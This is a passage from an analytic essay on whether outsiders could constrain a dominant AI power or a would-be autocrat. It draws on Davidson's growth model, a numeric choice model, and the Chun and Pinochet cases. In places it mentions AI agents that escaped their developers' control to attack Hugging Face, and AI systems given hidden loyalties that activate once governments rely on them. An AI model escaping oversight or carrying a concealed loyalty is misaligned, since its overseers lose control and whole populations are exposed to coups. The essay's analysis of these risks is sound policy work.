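Under most proposals for sharing the benefits of AI, the leader would give something to everyone else. *The Windfall Clause*, published by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, suggested that AI companies promise to donate part of their profits if they became extraordinarily large. A country could make a similar promise, and in return others might agree not to sabotage its projects, cut off its supplies or race against it.

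Such a bargain would be worth more to the leading AI power while it still needed other countries. The Community could offer Greece a market that Greek farmers and firms could not create themselves. A power that could make most goods with its own AI and robots would gain far less from tariff cuts or development loans.

Recognition is harder to replace, as Chun's wish for a White House visit showed. A dominant power might also want other states to accept its government as lawful, or to recognise its claims to resources in space, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating. Outsiders could make that recognition conditional. But a power that could take the resources anyway would gain only respectability by meeting the conditions, and Chun gave up little for that.

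Abundance might also help, because once AI had made a country extremely rich, a ruler could leave office with more wealth than he could ever use, and his successors would barely notice the expense. This might satisfy someone who held on to power mainly for comfort or safety, but it would do nothing for a ruler who wanted to decide how everyone else lived. A departing ruler would also face the old commitment problem, since the people who promised him safety could break their word once they controlled the AI systems that protected him.

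### The ruler's choice with AI

Suppose, in the choice model, that AI systems do most of the surveillance and policing, so the ruler expects repression to work 95 per cent of the time. Suppose also that he can replace nearly everything outsiders withhold, so they can impose a penalty of only 2. With the same illustrative values as before, staying is worth 95 − 2.5 − 2 = 90.5, and leaving is worth 30.

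| Situation | Value of trying to stay | Value of leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of success, penalty of 2 | 95 − 2.5 − 2 = 90.5 | 30 | Stays |
| The same, with a penalty of 20 | 95 − 2.5 − 20 = 72.5 | 30 | Stays |
| The same as the first row, with a much better retirement | 90.5 | 80 | Stays |
| Rivals have an even chance of destroying his AI systems | 47.5 − 26.25 − 2 = 19.25 | 30 | Leaves |

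The penalty of 20 that made the ruler leave when his officers had doubts is now far too small. Outsiders would have to impose a penalty above 62.5, which hardly any economic sanction could reach against a power that depended little on trade. Making retirement more attractive also helps, but the value of retirement would have to rise above 90.5.

Sabotage works better because it changes his chance of success. In the last row, it halves that chance from 95 to 47.5 per cent. He would leave if he thought the rivals had more than about a 42 per cent chance of destroying the systems he relied on and would attack only if he stayed. If he expected an attack either way, he would have no reason to leave.

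The figure of 95 per cent holds only if the AI systems obey the ruler, and he might wrongly take their obedience for granted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped their developers' control. A ruler who discovered that his own systems had escaped his control might come to value a safe exit, but he might no longer be able to hand over power in an orderly way.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

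The low penalty assumes a leader that no longer needs other countries much. Davidson's essay describes how a country could reach that position through economic growth, without a war. At present, growth is roughly exponential, so countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth could then speed up as the economy gets larger.

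He illustrates this with the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* sets how strongly size increases growth. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and the other at 40, and *k* is 0.001 a year. The larger economy begins by growing at 6 per cent a year and the smaller at 4 per cent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
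|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The formula gives infinite output before the end of year 17, so it can describe a real economy only for a limited time. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. A leader would need more than half of world output before it could pull away alone. Davidson thinks a leader could reach that share. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The comparison only makes sense for the ratio of American output to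 everyone else's, because eight times a quarter is more than the whole. Raising that ratio from 1:3 to 8:3 would give the United States about 73 per cent.

The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of the world's output. Davidson thinks a bloc that restricted its rivals' access to AI would be more likely than a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. But the bloc's members can refuse to go along, and they might worry that the largest member would later leave them behind too.

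Davidson's main doubt is whether the leader could stop others from copying its technology. Buyers can take robots apart, hackers can steal designs, and rivals can train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use. American companies would also want to sell abroad. If they sold AI services to German manufacturers, Germans would build many of the new machines in German factories. The US government would have to ban very profitable sales to prevent this. Current American policy instead favors selling abroad, since the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes a plan to establish dominance through technology exports.

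A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that copying would become much harder once AI systems had replaced human researchers, because foreign governments could no longer recruit those researchers as spies and a project with more advanced AI would be harder to hack. The commenter thinks even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or imposed an extremely strong embargo. This is plausible for secret research, but customers could still take a robot apart to copy its design.

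Even without deliberate secrecy, slow adoption of AI could leave other countries far behind. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* compares the effect to cyclists reaching a downhill stretch, where a fixed gap in time becomes a growing gap in distance. In its central scenario, delayed adoption leaves average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would otherwise be. Those countries would have little to offer a dominant AI power or withhold from it.

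Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that controlled access to the rest could stay ahead after others had copied its technology. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of those resources. If other countries saw the leader trying to secure the resources, they would have a strong reason to act before it succeeded.

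A single company would find it harder to become dominant. Davidson imagines one that controls the best AI and owns $1 trillion of factories and robots, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. If it doubled every year, as he had estimated for the period just after human-level AI, it would take more than eight years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else grew. He later judged much faster doubling more plausible, because the company's AI might by then be far beyond human level. But the company's own government could tax it, break it up or take control of it long before it overtook the rest of the world, so it would probably need the state's help.

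### People who can refuse

Outside pressure on Chun and Pinochet mattered mainly because both men depended on officers who could refuse them or, in Chile, warn outsiders.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this dependence. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems trained to obey him personally. Developers could also build in a hidden loyalty that activates only after governments rely on the systems. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup.

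The possibility that AI systems could replace military and police commanders matters more for outside leverage than any change in trade. Foreigners could threaten to cut off an air force commander's spare parts, or warn a police chief that he might go to prison. Such threats would not work on an AI system that had no use for a career or a visa. The system also would not leak a plan unless someone had designed it to report one.

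The change will probably be gradual. For some years AI companies will still need researchers, data centres will need technicians, and armies will need people to maintain their weapons. These people can resign, strike or warn outsiders, as the Chilean officers did. Their influence is greatest when few others can do their jobs, so it will decline as AI systems learn to do them. Staff who wait for clear proof of a coup before acting may have lost their influence by then.

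AI systems could also take over some of the officers' role in refusing orders. Developers can train them to reject illegal orders and let independent auditors check them for hidden loyalties, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. In one respect this would be more reliable than human conscience, because a well-trained system would not give in out of fear or ambition. But a ruler who controlled the training could remove the refusal from every copy at once, which Chun could not do with officers who remembered Kwangju.

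Courts are similarly limited because they rely on others to enforce their rulings. The Chilean constitutional court's ruling of 1985 helped make the plebiscite honest because it came three years before the vote and officials carried it out. A court could order a dominant AI company to stop what it was doing, but if the police relied on that company's systems, the judges would need another way to enforce the order against the people who ran the data centres.

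### Conditions before the lead is decisive

Outsiders would do better to set conditions while the leading country still needed foreign chips, customers and staff. The European Community could demand the most from countries before they joined, and the European Union found it harder to discipline Hungary and Poland once they were members. With AI, outsiders would lose leverage as the leader came to need them less, whether or not they had given it anything.

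A promise made early helps only if it is hard to break later. A leading AI power could sign an agreement to share its AI and then ignore it after pulling further ahead. It would have more trouble undoing an arrangement in which allies ran some of the essential chip factories, several institutions held copies of the most capable models, and inspectors had permanent access to the largest data centres. Pinochet accepted the junta's unanimity rule in the 1970s, when he still needed the other commanders, and it remained an obstacle to him in 1988.

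Governments have begun to discuss such arrangements but have made little progress. According to Uuk, the EU is renewing its push for a global AI pact in the hope that Trump's losses in the November midterm elections will make agreement easier. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter to EU leaders asks them to support it. A board with no control over chips or data centres would have little to withhold, but it could at least define which steps its members considered dangerous.

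The leading country would have to agree to a deal while it was strong enough to get good terms but still needed them. It might accept if it feared that a rival would overtake it or that others would sabotage its projects. Its allies have a better chance of persuading it than its enemies because they supply many of the things it needs, but they also depend on it for their defence. They would have to risk a quarrel over a danger that still looked uncertain. After the executions in Spain in 1975, the Community's members would not risk even their trade with the country.
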